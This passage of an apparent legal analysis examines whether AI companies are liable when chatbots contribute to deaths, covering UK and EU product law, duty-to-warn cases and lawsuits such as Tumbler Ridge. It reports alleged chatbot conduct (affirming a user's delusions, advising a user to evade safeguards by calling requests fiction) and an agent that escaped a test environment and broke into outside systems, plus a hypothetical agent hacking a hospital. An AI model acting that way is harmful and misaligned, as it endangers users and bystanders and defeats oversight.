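| Party | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of standalone AI software | Probably not liable | Liable as a manufacturer |
| Maker of a defective component | Liable if the component counts as a product | Liable if the manufacturer included it or agreed to it |
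| Firm that substantially modifies a product | Unclear | Liable as a manufacturer, except for parts it did not affect |
| Importer | Liable if it imports to supply others | Liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Manufacturer's authorised representative | Not liable in that role | Liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Warehouse and delivery company | Not usually liable | Liable if there is no importer or representative in the EU |
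| Distributor | Liable if it fails to identify the producer, importer or its supplier | Liable if it fails to identify one of the parties above, or its supplier, within a month |
| Online marketplace | Not usually liable | Treated as a distributor if it appears to be the seller |

The authorised representative could be especially useful to families, because a company that delivers its chatbot over the internet may have no importer or warehouse. The EU's AI Act requires many foreign AI companies to appoint a representative. Component makers can also be liable, so a family in France could try to sue a model supplier without showing the kind of close involvement that Megan Garcia alleged against Google.

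The directive makes all liable companies jointly and severally liable. It also prevents a company from reducing what it owes because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If McGee had crashed in an EU country under the new rules and the court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the family the full compensation under national law, even if McGee was partly to blame.

In England, the Law Commission's proposed definition of a product would add developers of standalone AI software and the companies behind online platforms to those who can be liable under the 1987 Act. If the rest of the Act stayed the same, these companies would also be jointly and severally liable, and the family in the triage example could sue the model developer without proving that it had hidden anything. But if Parliament adopted the new definition without deciding who counts as the importer of downloaded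 software, a family could have a strong claim against a foreign developer but no one in Britain to sue.

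## Is the developer liable when a user of the AI system kills someone else?

A developer is usually not liable when a user kills someone else, because English and American courts rarely make anyone pay for another person's deliberate crime. They make exceptions for defendants who controlled the killer, had a special reason to warn the victim, or helped create the danger. Families are now asking American judges to apply those exceptions to chatbot companies.

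In other respects these families are better placed than Adam Raine's parents. The victim may never have used the chatbot, in which case the company has no contract to rely on and usually cannot blame her for what happened. The remaining question under the derivative condition is whether the victim, if she had survived, could have sued the company for what the attacker did.

### The general rule in England

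In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, were on a training exercise on an island. The three officers in charge allegedly went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and ran it into another one. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers had legal control over the boys and could easily have foreseen that boys escaping from an island would take a boat.

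*Smith v Littlewoods* (1987) shows how narrow this exception is. Littlewoods had bought a disused cinema in Scotland to demolish. Youths broke in and started a fire, which spread to the neighbours' buildings. Littlewoods did not know that anyone had been lighting fires there, and the Lords held that it was not liable. Lord Goff explained that people generally have no duty to stop others from doing deliberate harm. His exceptions included cases where the defendant has taken responsibility for the victim's safety, is responsible for controlling the wrongdoer, or has created a danger that someone else might "spark off". His example of the last was a person who keeps fireworks in an unlocked shed where boys are likely to find them.

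A chatbot company has much less control over a user than a borstal officer has over a prisoner, because it can close his account but cannot keep him at home. The fireworks comparison is more promising for families, at least where the chatbot allegedly made the user more dangerous.

In England, knowing about a threat is not enough to make someone liable for failing to prevent a killing. In *Mitchell v Glasgow City Council* (2009), a council tenant had repeatedly threatened to kill his neighbour. The council told the tenant at a meeting that he could lose his home, but did not tell the neighbour about the meeting. The tenant went home and fatally beat the neighbour. The neighbour's widow and daughter sued, and the Lords held that the council had no duty to warn him because it had never taken responsibility for his safety. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), a former psychiatric patient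 murdered a young girl. He had allegedly told hospital staff that a child would die after he left. Her mother's claim failed because the hospital could not have known which child was in danger.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce followed this approach. Pinsent Masons quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a "bad actor" misuses an AI system, unless the system was "obviously dangerous" or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. Freshfields explains an "obviously dangerous" system as one without suitable safeguards or controls. The taskforce added that the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would need to be for liability.

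The second exception is less helpful to families than it sounds, because it does not specify when a company "should" act. Under *Mitchell*, a company usually need not act unless it has taken on responsibility for the victim. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers at least has the power to intervene, unlike one that has published its model for anyone to download.

The taskforce's conclusion also assumes that the user is misusing the system. That assumption fits a man who asks a chatbot to help him plan a shooting, but it fits much less well for a mentally ill man who uses a chatbot for company and is persuaded by it that his relatives are trying to kill him.

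### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

American law gives families more legal support for such a claim. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

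Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or the police. The duty came from the special relationship between therapist and patient. Justice Clark dissented, partly because he feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and so become more dangerous.

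California later narrowed the duty, and a therapist is now liable for failing to protect a victim only if the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. In *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a boy who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not said which child he meant.

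A family may not need to rely on *Tarasoff* if the company helped to cause the attack. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers raced after him in separate cars, and one of them forced Ronald Weirum's car off the road, killing him. In *Weirum v RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court held the station liable to his widow and children. They did not have to show a special relationship, because the station's broadcasts had created the danger, and it was no defence that the station had used only words.

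*Weirum* is a better precedent than *Tarasoff* for a victim's family when a chatbot encouraged the killer. Its important weakness is that the teenager in *Weirum* was driving carelessly and did not mean to kill anyone. A radio station can more easily foresee that a race will cause a crash than a chatbot company can foresee that a conversation will end in murder.

Strict product liability may also help the family, since California's courts extended it to bystanders in 1969. Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that the family must still prove that the chatbot was a defective product and that it was a "substantial factor" in the death. The substantial-factor test usually gives the same result as the but-for test.

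In a further case, *Doe v Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a modelling site for not warning her about two men who used the site to find women, whom they drugged and raped. The owner allegedly knew about the men. A federal appeals court ruled that the law protecting websites from claims over their users' posts did not block her claim. It did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn her, although the law firm WSHB cites the case as recognising a limited duty to warn where a website knows of a specific danger.

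### The estate of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He had a history of mental illness and had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours. His estate alleges in a lawsuit, summarised by its lawyers Hagens Berman, that ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him.

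The bank administering Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft in San Francisco in December 2025. Microsoft allegedly approved the release of GPT-4o knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. The claims are for strict liability, negligence, unfair business practices, wrongful death and survival, according to Daily Journal. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions, agreed that his mother was spying on him through a printer, made him emotionally dependent on it and failed to direct him towards mental health care.

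The conversations that were public when the estate sued did not show Soelberg discussing a plan to kill his mother. That makes a claim based on *Tarasoff* difficult, because OpenAI could argue that he never made a threat for it to report. The estate has a better argument under *Weirum*, because it alleges that ChatGPT itself turned Soelberg against her. OpenAI would probably reply that he was ill long before he used ChatGPT, and that agreeing with a delusion is very different from encouraging a murder.

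His illness may still help the estate. A court is less likely to treat a killing as a free and informed choice, and so as an intervening act, if the killer acted on a delusion the defendant had encouraged. The House of Lords used similar reasoning about suicide in *Corr*.

No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg denied a motion to dismiss the case brought by Soelberg's estate (Hagens Berman), but the ruling concerned only whether the two cases could run at the same time (Courthouse News).

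An English court might treat the two estates differently. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman killed her mother during a psychotic episode after her carers negligently failed to get her back into hospital. The Supreme Court rejected the daughter's claim for damages because she could not recover for the consequences of her own crime. That principle would not bar a claim by Adams's estate, but the estate would face the duty problem in *Mitchell*. Even if it won, the damages would probably be small unless a relative had depended on Adams for money.

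### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded several other people. The widow of one of the men has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A wounded woman from Pennsylvania has also sued (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). Her suit names OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Because she survived, hers is an ordinary injury claim, but it raises the same question about OpenAI's duty.

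OpenAI has asked the court to throw out a claim over the shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The second argument does not depend on the first, because OpenAI says the law did not require it to act even if it did know of the danger.

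Florida's courts are less receptive than California's to a duty to warn. In *Boynton v Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* and held that a psychiatrist was not liable for failing to warn a man whom his patient later killed. Florida has since required psychiatrists to tell the police about some specific threats, but that requirement does not cover chatbot companies. The widow may do better with the rule in *McCain v Florida Power* (1992) that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" must take reasonable care to reduce it. She could argue that a chatbot creates such a risk when it answers a gunman's questions about an attack, whether or not anyone at the company read the questions.

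OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment. The widow has replied that it does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is a useful precedent for her. In that case, a man closely followed a manual for contract killers when he murdered three people, and a federal appeals court let the victims' relatives sue the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession and bans violent uses of ChatGPT.

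The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these arguments. If the widow wins, she may avoid the division of fault that reduced Tesla's share in *Benavides*. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997 that a careless defendant generally could not reduce its share by blaming a criminal who had acted deliberately. The state changed that rule in 2023 for some claims against property owners.

### Tumbler Ridge and other attacks

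The cases over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may matter more to the law on warnings than the Florida cases. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's government sued in October.

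OpenAI's systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for gun violence in June 2025. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. According to the families, OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations had played any part in the decision. Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

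In a motion made public on 7 December 2026, OpenAI argued that it did not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also said that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's requests and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It said that she complained about newer versions and cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90 per cent.

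Those refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, and that OpenAI's software had detected a problem many times, although that is different from an employee knowing about a threat. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional. If the full logs confirm this, the families can argue that OpenAI's own product helped her avoid detection.

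They also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which will be harder to prove. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for letting the terrorist group Islamic State use their platforms. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. The families could answer that ChatGPT did more than carry other people's messages, but they would still need to show that OpenAI itself knew what ChatGPT was helping with.

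So far Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has ruled only on what can be kept secret. On 3 December she refused to keep all the conversations sealed but allowed narrow redactions, including of instructions for making weapons. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law on the privacy of electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. Even if it did, that law allows companies to tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life, so it would have been a weak excuse for not warning them.

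OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The province's Family Compensation Act descends from Lord Campbell's Act and has long let relatives recover only financial losses. If its rules applied, the parents of a murdered schoolchild might recover very little, as they would in England. A judge might have to apply the same rules even if the cases stayed in California.

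Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

### Should a company have to report what it reads?

The families' best argument is that OpenAI already monitors conversations and has people who investigate the alarming ones. In April 2026 it said publicly that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If its investigators decide that a user is likely to shoot people, OpenAI may be the only organisation that has seen the threat, and calling the police is a very small burden compared with the lives it might save.

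OpenAI's best argument is that a duty to report would push it to monitor all its users. A psychotherapist knows a few dozen patients well, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users it has never met, including novelists and angry but harmless people. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 1,000 of them are seriously planning to kill someone. A monitoring system that detects 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would produce 900 correct alerts and about a million false ones. If human reviewers then dismissed 99 per cent of the false alerts and none of the correct ones, the police would receive about 10,900 reports, of which only about one in twelve would concern a real plan.

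Many of the other eleven would involve someone who was ill or frightened, and an armed police visit could lead to someone being hurt. Justice Clark's worry in *Tarasoff* also applies here, because a person who expects a chatbot to report him may stop telling it anything, including things that might have led it to send him to a doctor.

These are good reasons not to make companies report every flagged conversation, but weaker reasons for having no duty at all. A court could limit the duty to cases where a human reviewer had already concluded that a threat was credible, which would not require the company to search any more conversations than it does now. That duty would cover Tumbler Ridge if the families' account of the investigators' advice is true, but it would probably not help Adams's estate.

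A company could avoid a duty based on actual knowledge by employing fewer reviewers. That risk is limited, because a company that stopped looking for violent users would be easier to sue for careless design. Parliament or Congress could deal with the problem better than a judge, by setting a minimum level of monitoring and a threshold for reports in a statute, but would then have to decide openly how much surveillance to accept.

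Families would also have to prove that a report to the police would have saved someone. In Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the closure of the account and the shooting in February, so the families must show that the police would have taken the shooter's guns or done something else that would still have made a difference by then.

### When no human meant any harm

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to complete a large set of calculations as cheaply as possible. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers to use their processing power, the computers fail, and a patient dies. If a criminal had ordered the break-in, the developer could rely on the general rule in *Littlewoods*. But this user wanted only cheap calculations, so the developer cannot blame the death on another person's deliberate crime.

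The UK taskforce's stricter view of foreseeable autonomous acts therefore applies here, and its conclusion on bad actors does not protect the developer. *Dorset Yacht* supports the distinction, because a company that designs an agent, sets its permissions and can switch it off has at least as much control over it as the officers had over the boys.

A developer would also struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. According to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, OpenAI reportedly disclosed in July 2026 that an agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without direct instructions from a person. After that incident, a careful company would plan for agents that attack other people's computers, even though nobody could have predicted which hospital an agent would choose.

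A company is not vicariously liable for software, so the patient's family would still have to prove that someone at the company had been careless, for instance by giving the agent unrestricted internet access. Freshfields notes that it may not always be clear whether anyone is legally responsible for what an autonomous system does.

The distinction also gives developers a reason to call an agent's behaviour misuse. If the user had told the agent to finish the work "whatever it takes", the developer would say that the user had invited the break-in, and the user would say that he had only meant the agent to work quickly. The family would need the agent's log to find out how it had interpreted the instruction.

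## Have such claims compensated families and made companies safer?

According to Hansard, Campbell predicted in August 1846 that large awards would teach a lesson to railway companies that did without proper equipment or competent staff "from a spirit of false economy". The Act was therefore meant both to support bereaved families and to make deaths expensive enough that companies would prevent them.

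### What the railways paid

Whether a family was paid depended heavily on whether its relative had been a passenger or an employee of the railway. The historian R. W. Kostal concluded in *Law and English Railway Capitalism* (1994) that passengers generally won their injury cases against the railways and employees generally lost, because Victorian judges wanted those outcomes. *The Tay Bridge disaster and the major personal injury claim* (Shiels, 2015) quotes Kostal's account that by the 1850s the companies were asking Parliament to treat passengers, like workers, as having accepted the risks of steam travel. They had not succeeded by 1875, when Kostal's study ends.

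The award that most alarmed the railway companies came in June 1861. A landowner named Pym, aged 41, had died the year before at Hatfield, on the Great Northern Railway, when a cracked rail broke. The company had turned the old rail over and reused it. Pym had an income of almost £4,000 a year. He left a wife and nine children but no will, so most of his property went to his eldest son. The jury gave the widow £1,000 and each of the eight younger children £1,500, a total of £13,000.

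The Spectator called the case the "reductio ad absurdum" of Lord Campbell's Act. It argued that Pym's death had not destroyed his land, and that the law of inheritance had deprived the younger children of it, as it would have if he had died of cholera. It added that a railway had to carry everyone at the same fare and could not charge a rich man more to cover the larger damages due if he was killed. It suggested a legal limit on damages, perhaps one year's income. The argument about inheritance is only partly right, because a father who lived would probably have saved for his younger children out of his income. The courts later upheld the family's right to claim for that kind of loss.

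The chairmen of the main railway companies met that summer to plan an approach to Parliament, but they did not get a general cap on compensation. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868*, reproduced by the Irish Statute Book, let the Board of Trade appoint an arbitrator to decide compensation for a death or injury, but only if the company and the family both asked for one.

Many claims never reached a jury. When the Tay Bridge collapsed under a train in December 1879, killing everyone on board, the North British Railway settled all the claims privately. The claims fell under Scottish law, but the bargaining would have looked much the same in England. Shiels traced the largest claim through the company's letters. David Jobson, a 41-year-old Dundee merchant, left a widow and five children. Her solicitor first asked for £20,000. The company secretary asked for Jobson's tax returns, the rent of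 his house and the number of his servants, then offered £3,500, which would produce £175 a year for ever. They settled in late 1880 at £5,400, about thirteen and a half times the £400 a year that Jobson had declared to the tax authorities.

Mrs Jobson did well, but most of the other families received far less. On the first anniversary, *The Times* remarked that the company had been fortunate, because nobody of high position had died and the claims were small. After settling most of the claims, the company asked the public relief fund to return the £500 it had donated.

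### Did the claims make trains safer?

The Spectator doubted that large awards improved safety. The shareholders paid them, while the engineer responsible for the cracked rail and the managers who ran the traffic lost nothing. It thought the awards only made directors fight harder against valid claims. Defenders of the Act replied that rich and poor travelled on the same trains, so even if a company did not fear paying for a mechanic's death, it would have to protect him in order to protect the landowner in first class.

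This defence of an unequal system is ingenious, but it works only while everyone uses the same service. A version of a chatbot made only for teenagers would have no rich breadwinners among its users. In England, a claim over a schoolboy's death costs about £20,000, so the company would have little financial reason to fear one.

The early accident figures are too poor to test Campbell's prediction by comparing passengers, whose families could sue, with railway workers, whose families mostly could not. An Act of 1840 required companies to report accidents that caused injury, but some sent no reports, and those that did apparently thought they had to count only passengers. Parliament tried to correct this in 1871. Even with good figures the comparison would be rough, because railway work such as coupling wagons was more dangerous than travelling as a passenger.

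The clearest improvements came from regulation. Government inspectors spent years urging companies to adopt better brakes and signalling. Many did, perhaps partly to avoid claims, but others still had not by 1889, 43 years after families gained the right to sue. In June that year, part of an excursion train ran backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind, killing about eighty people, many of them children. Within three months Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to make companies fit automatic brakes to passenger trains and keep a safe distance between trains.

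A broken rail killed four more passengers at Hatfield in October 2000, 140 years after Pym. Railtrack, which owned the line, admitted liability, and one family received £1 million in the last of the four fatal claims to settle, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *£1mn damages for Hatfield victim*. The criminal courts eventually fined Railtrack's successor and its maintenance contractor a total of £11 million. The civil claims had compensated the families, but the fines, unlike damages, did not depend on what the dead passengers had earned.

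### Death claims against AI companies

Lawsuits against AI companies have multiplied. On 7 November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product liability suits, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. By 1 December 2026, the group of cases coordinated in San Francisco alone included 33 suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge shooting had led to another 37 suits.

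Many of these claims do not concern deaths. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination did. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in October. One was for Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who took his own life, and the other two were for people who said ChatGPT had made them psychotic but who were recovering. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) describes a suit by another living plaintiff, James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him.

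The table counts deaths, not lawsuits, and includes only those that court papers, lawyers' announcements or press reports identify.

| Defendant and type of death | Deaths | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Google: suicides of users | 2 | Settled |
| OpenAI: suicides of users | 9 | No reported settlement or trial |
| OpenAI: user who stopped her medication | 1 | No reported settlement or trial |
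| OpenAI: people killed by users | 8 | No reported settlement or trial |
| Google's Gemini: suicide of a user | 1 | No reported settlement or trial |
| Total | 21 | 2 settled |

Seven of the nine suicides are those of Adam Raine, the four others in the coordination request, Habib, and Stein-Erik Soelberg. The other two are a man of 40, whose mother sued in January 2026, and a Canadian woman of 24, whose mother sued in June (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In the Gemini claim, filed in March, a father alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself (Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026)).

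The eight people killed by users are Suzanne Adams, one of the men shot at Florida State University, and six victims at Tumbler Ridge. The law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven Tumbler Ridge suits in April, one of them for a 12-year-old girl who survived, and the count of six rests on the assumption that the others are for the six people who died at the school. The true total is probably higher than 21, because some of the 33 coordinated suits may concern unpublicized deaths.

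No court appears to have permanently dismissed or tried any of these 21 claims, and no chatbot company has publicly confirmed paying a family a particular sum. The only verdicts have come in cases about cars. In 2023 a Californian jury cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, a driver whose family blamed Autopilot. Tesla lost *Benavides*, but its appeal is pending, so that family may not yet have received the company's money.

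The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on consumer protection law. They may win penalties or changes to the product, but such suits do not replace a dependant's own claim.

### The Garcia settlement

On 7 January 2026 Google and Character.AI told the court in Florida that they had agreed to settle Megan Garcia's claim over the death of her son. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the judge dismissed the case the same day and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle four other suits, in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the five cases concerned injuries to under-age users, including two suicides. Besides Garcia's son, a 13-year-old girl from Colorado had killed herself.

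The parties did not disclose how much the families would receive or how the two companies would split the cost. It is also not known whether either company promised to change its product, or what will happen to the documents Garcia's lawyers obtained. Fortune (2026) reported that the families' lawyers and Character.AI declined to comment and that Google did not immediately respond.

The settlement spared Garcia the risk that an appeal court would decide that a chatbot's words were protected speech, or that Google was too remote from the app to be liable. It also almost certainly paid her more than an English court could have awarded. It is less clear that the settlement hurt the companies. Fortune values Google's 2024 deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders at $2.7 billion. If each of the five families had received $20 million, the total would have been less than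 4 per cent of that.

### What the companies changed

Chatbot companies have made several safety changes since the first suits. The table shows the most important ones alongside the events that came shortly before them.

| Change | Events shortly before it |
|---|---|
| August 2025: Meta says its chatbots will stop discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers | Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules |
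| September 2025: OpenAI announces and launches parental controls | The Raines sued; the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, opened an inquiry |
| November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Several families sued; the same inquiry; a new Californian law; a bill in the Senate |
| Early 2026: OpenAI changes its rules on when to alert the police | The Tumbler Ridge shooting; Canadian ministers demanded changes |

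OpenAI's parental controls are the strongest evidence that the lawsuits have made companies safer. The company announced them on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued and nine days before the regulator opened its inquiry. OpenAI had probably begun work on them before the suit, since a week is hardly long enough to design such a system, but the suit seems at least to have sped up the work. It is harder to say how much of that was due to fear of paying damages. The complaint put Adam's conversations with ChatGPT in newspapers around the world, and OpenAI might have reacted in the same way if his parents had published them without suing.

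Character.AI's history suggests that lawsuits alone were not enough to make the company safer. It introduced some protections for teenagers in October 2024, when Garcia sued, and later added parental controls. But it still let teenagers have open-ended conversations with its characters for another year. It announced a ban on these conversations on 29 October 2025, the day after two senators introduced a bill to forbid AI companions for minors.

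In the other two cases, the companies acted before any family had sued over the events. Meta was responding to a journalist, and OpenAI to a government that had summoned its executives to Ottawa and threatened to legislate. The Tumbler Ridge families did not sue until the end of April. A general fear of lawsuits may still have influenced both companies, especially OpenAI, which already faced a dozen suits.

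It is also unclear how many deaths these changes have prevented. Habib died in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. In August the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Two months later, the states alleged in their complaints that some of its guardrails were still easy to get round, Bernard and Hendrix report. One death does not show that a safeguard is useless, because nobody can count the deaths it prevented. To measure the effect, researchers would need OpenAI to release figures on dangerous conversations before and after each change.

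### Research on liability and deaths

No study appears to have measured whether lawsuits reduce deaths linked to AI. Economists have studied the question for cars, aircraft and hospitals, and their results conflict. These studies usually compare places or people before and after a change in the right to sue.

The best evidence that liability saves lives comes from car accident law. Starting in the 1970s, some American states adopted "no-fault" laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue the driver who hit them. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), compared states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that reducing liability increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent.

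Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found nearly the opposite for other accidents. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), they examined state laws passed between 1981 and 2000, most of which made it harder to sue or limited damages. They estimated that these laws led to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road deaths. They argued that lower legal costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people used more of them. That would support the legal scholar John McGinnis's warning, quoted in JURIST, that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. But states that restrict lawsuits also differ from other states in ways that are hard to measure, and not every reform in the study was linked to fewer deaths.

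*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, has a neater design. It studies a 1994 law in which Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok found that an aircraft became less likely to crash once it passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots who could no longer sue took more care. The aircraft had been built long before, so the study provides little evidence on whether liability leads to better designs. The explanation also depends on potential victims being able to protect themselves, and a suicidal 15-year-old is much less able to do that than a pilot.

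Two more studies looked at hospitals. American soldiers treated in military hospitals cannot sue for negligence, but their relatives treated in the same hospitals can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) to estimate that the hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to them. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that hospital safety gradually got worse there compared with states that had not changed their rules.

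These studies do not give a single figure that could be applied to chatbots. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell offer a more useful guide in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argue that lawsuits add little safety where regulators already set strict standards and customers avoid dangerous products. By that reasoning, claims should improve safety more for chatbots than for airliners. Chatbots had few safety rules of their own before late 2025, and users cannot easily tell which models are more likely to encourage a delusion. But Polinsky and Shavell also stress how much of the money goes on legal costs, and their argument will apply more strongly to chatbots as regulators catch up.

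### Settlements and secrecy

A claim can also make a product safer by revealing what its maker knew, whatever the damages. This happened, but only narrowly, after Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Chevrolet lost power. An engineer working for her parents discovered that General Motors had changed the design of the ignition switch without changing its part number, which had helped to hide the fault in older cars. Their lawsuit exposed a defect that regulators had missed, but the company settled in September 2013 on confidential terms, and drivers went on using the cars without being told until a recall began five months later, in February 2014. The company's compensation scheme eventually accepted 124 death claims.

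AI cases have already produced some information of this kind. The Tumbler Ridge suits led to an order to make public most of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. In *Benavides*, an expert hired by the families recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. Garcia's case reached the stage where her lawyers could demand internal documents, but it ended before a trial, where engineers from Google or Character.AI might have had to explain them in public.

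It would be unfair to expect Garcia to refuse the money for the sake of other people's children. Courts and legislatures can deal with secrecy more directly. Since 1990, a Florida statute has prohibited court orders that conceal a "public hazard" and made agreements that do so unenforceable. The statute could let a company keep the amount of a settlement private but not evidence that its product is still dangerous. It is unclear whether a chatbot is a public hazard under the statute, and how far the statute applies in a federal court.

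Settlements also tend to reward families whose evidence would look worst to a jury. All 21 deaths in the table involve chatbots, and in many of the cases relatives or investigators found shocking conversations that anyone could understand. None involves a hospital tool like the one in the sepsis example. That may be because such tools have killed nobody, or because a family that knows only that a patient waited five hours has no reason to suspect the software. A company that settles the shocking cases and hears nothing about the others will have the strongest incentive to fix failures that would bring bad publicity, even though other failures, such as ranking a patient wrongly, can also be fatal.

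## Would insurance or a compensation fund serve families better?

A family that brings a dependants' claim must find a company to blame before it receives anything, and may wait years. Legislatures have tried other ways to pay the families of people killed by new machines or medicines. Some have made insurers pay first and recover the money later. Others have made businesses pay fixed sums without proof of carelessness, or set up public funds.

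A hypothetical case shows how these schemes differ. A delivery robot coming down a steep pavement fails to detect a man leaving a shop and knocks him over. He hits his head on the kerb and dies. He was 40, with the same take-home pay and family as the mother in the earlier examples, so a dependants' claim for lost support and bereavement is worth £677,120. A delivery company operated the robot, another company built it, and a third trained the software that detects pedestrians.

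Robots of this kind have already caused injuries. In Tallinn, on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot drove onto a crossing against a red light and a city bus hit it, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* (2026). The bus driver had braked sharply, and up to nine passengers fell and were hurt. Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals lined up. The bus company alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived. Starship denied this, citing its own telemetry.

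In England, the man's family could bring a strict liability claim against the robot's manufacturer, because the robot is a physical product. They would still have to show that the robot was defective, and the manufacturer might be abroad or insolvent.

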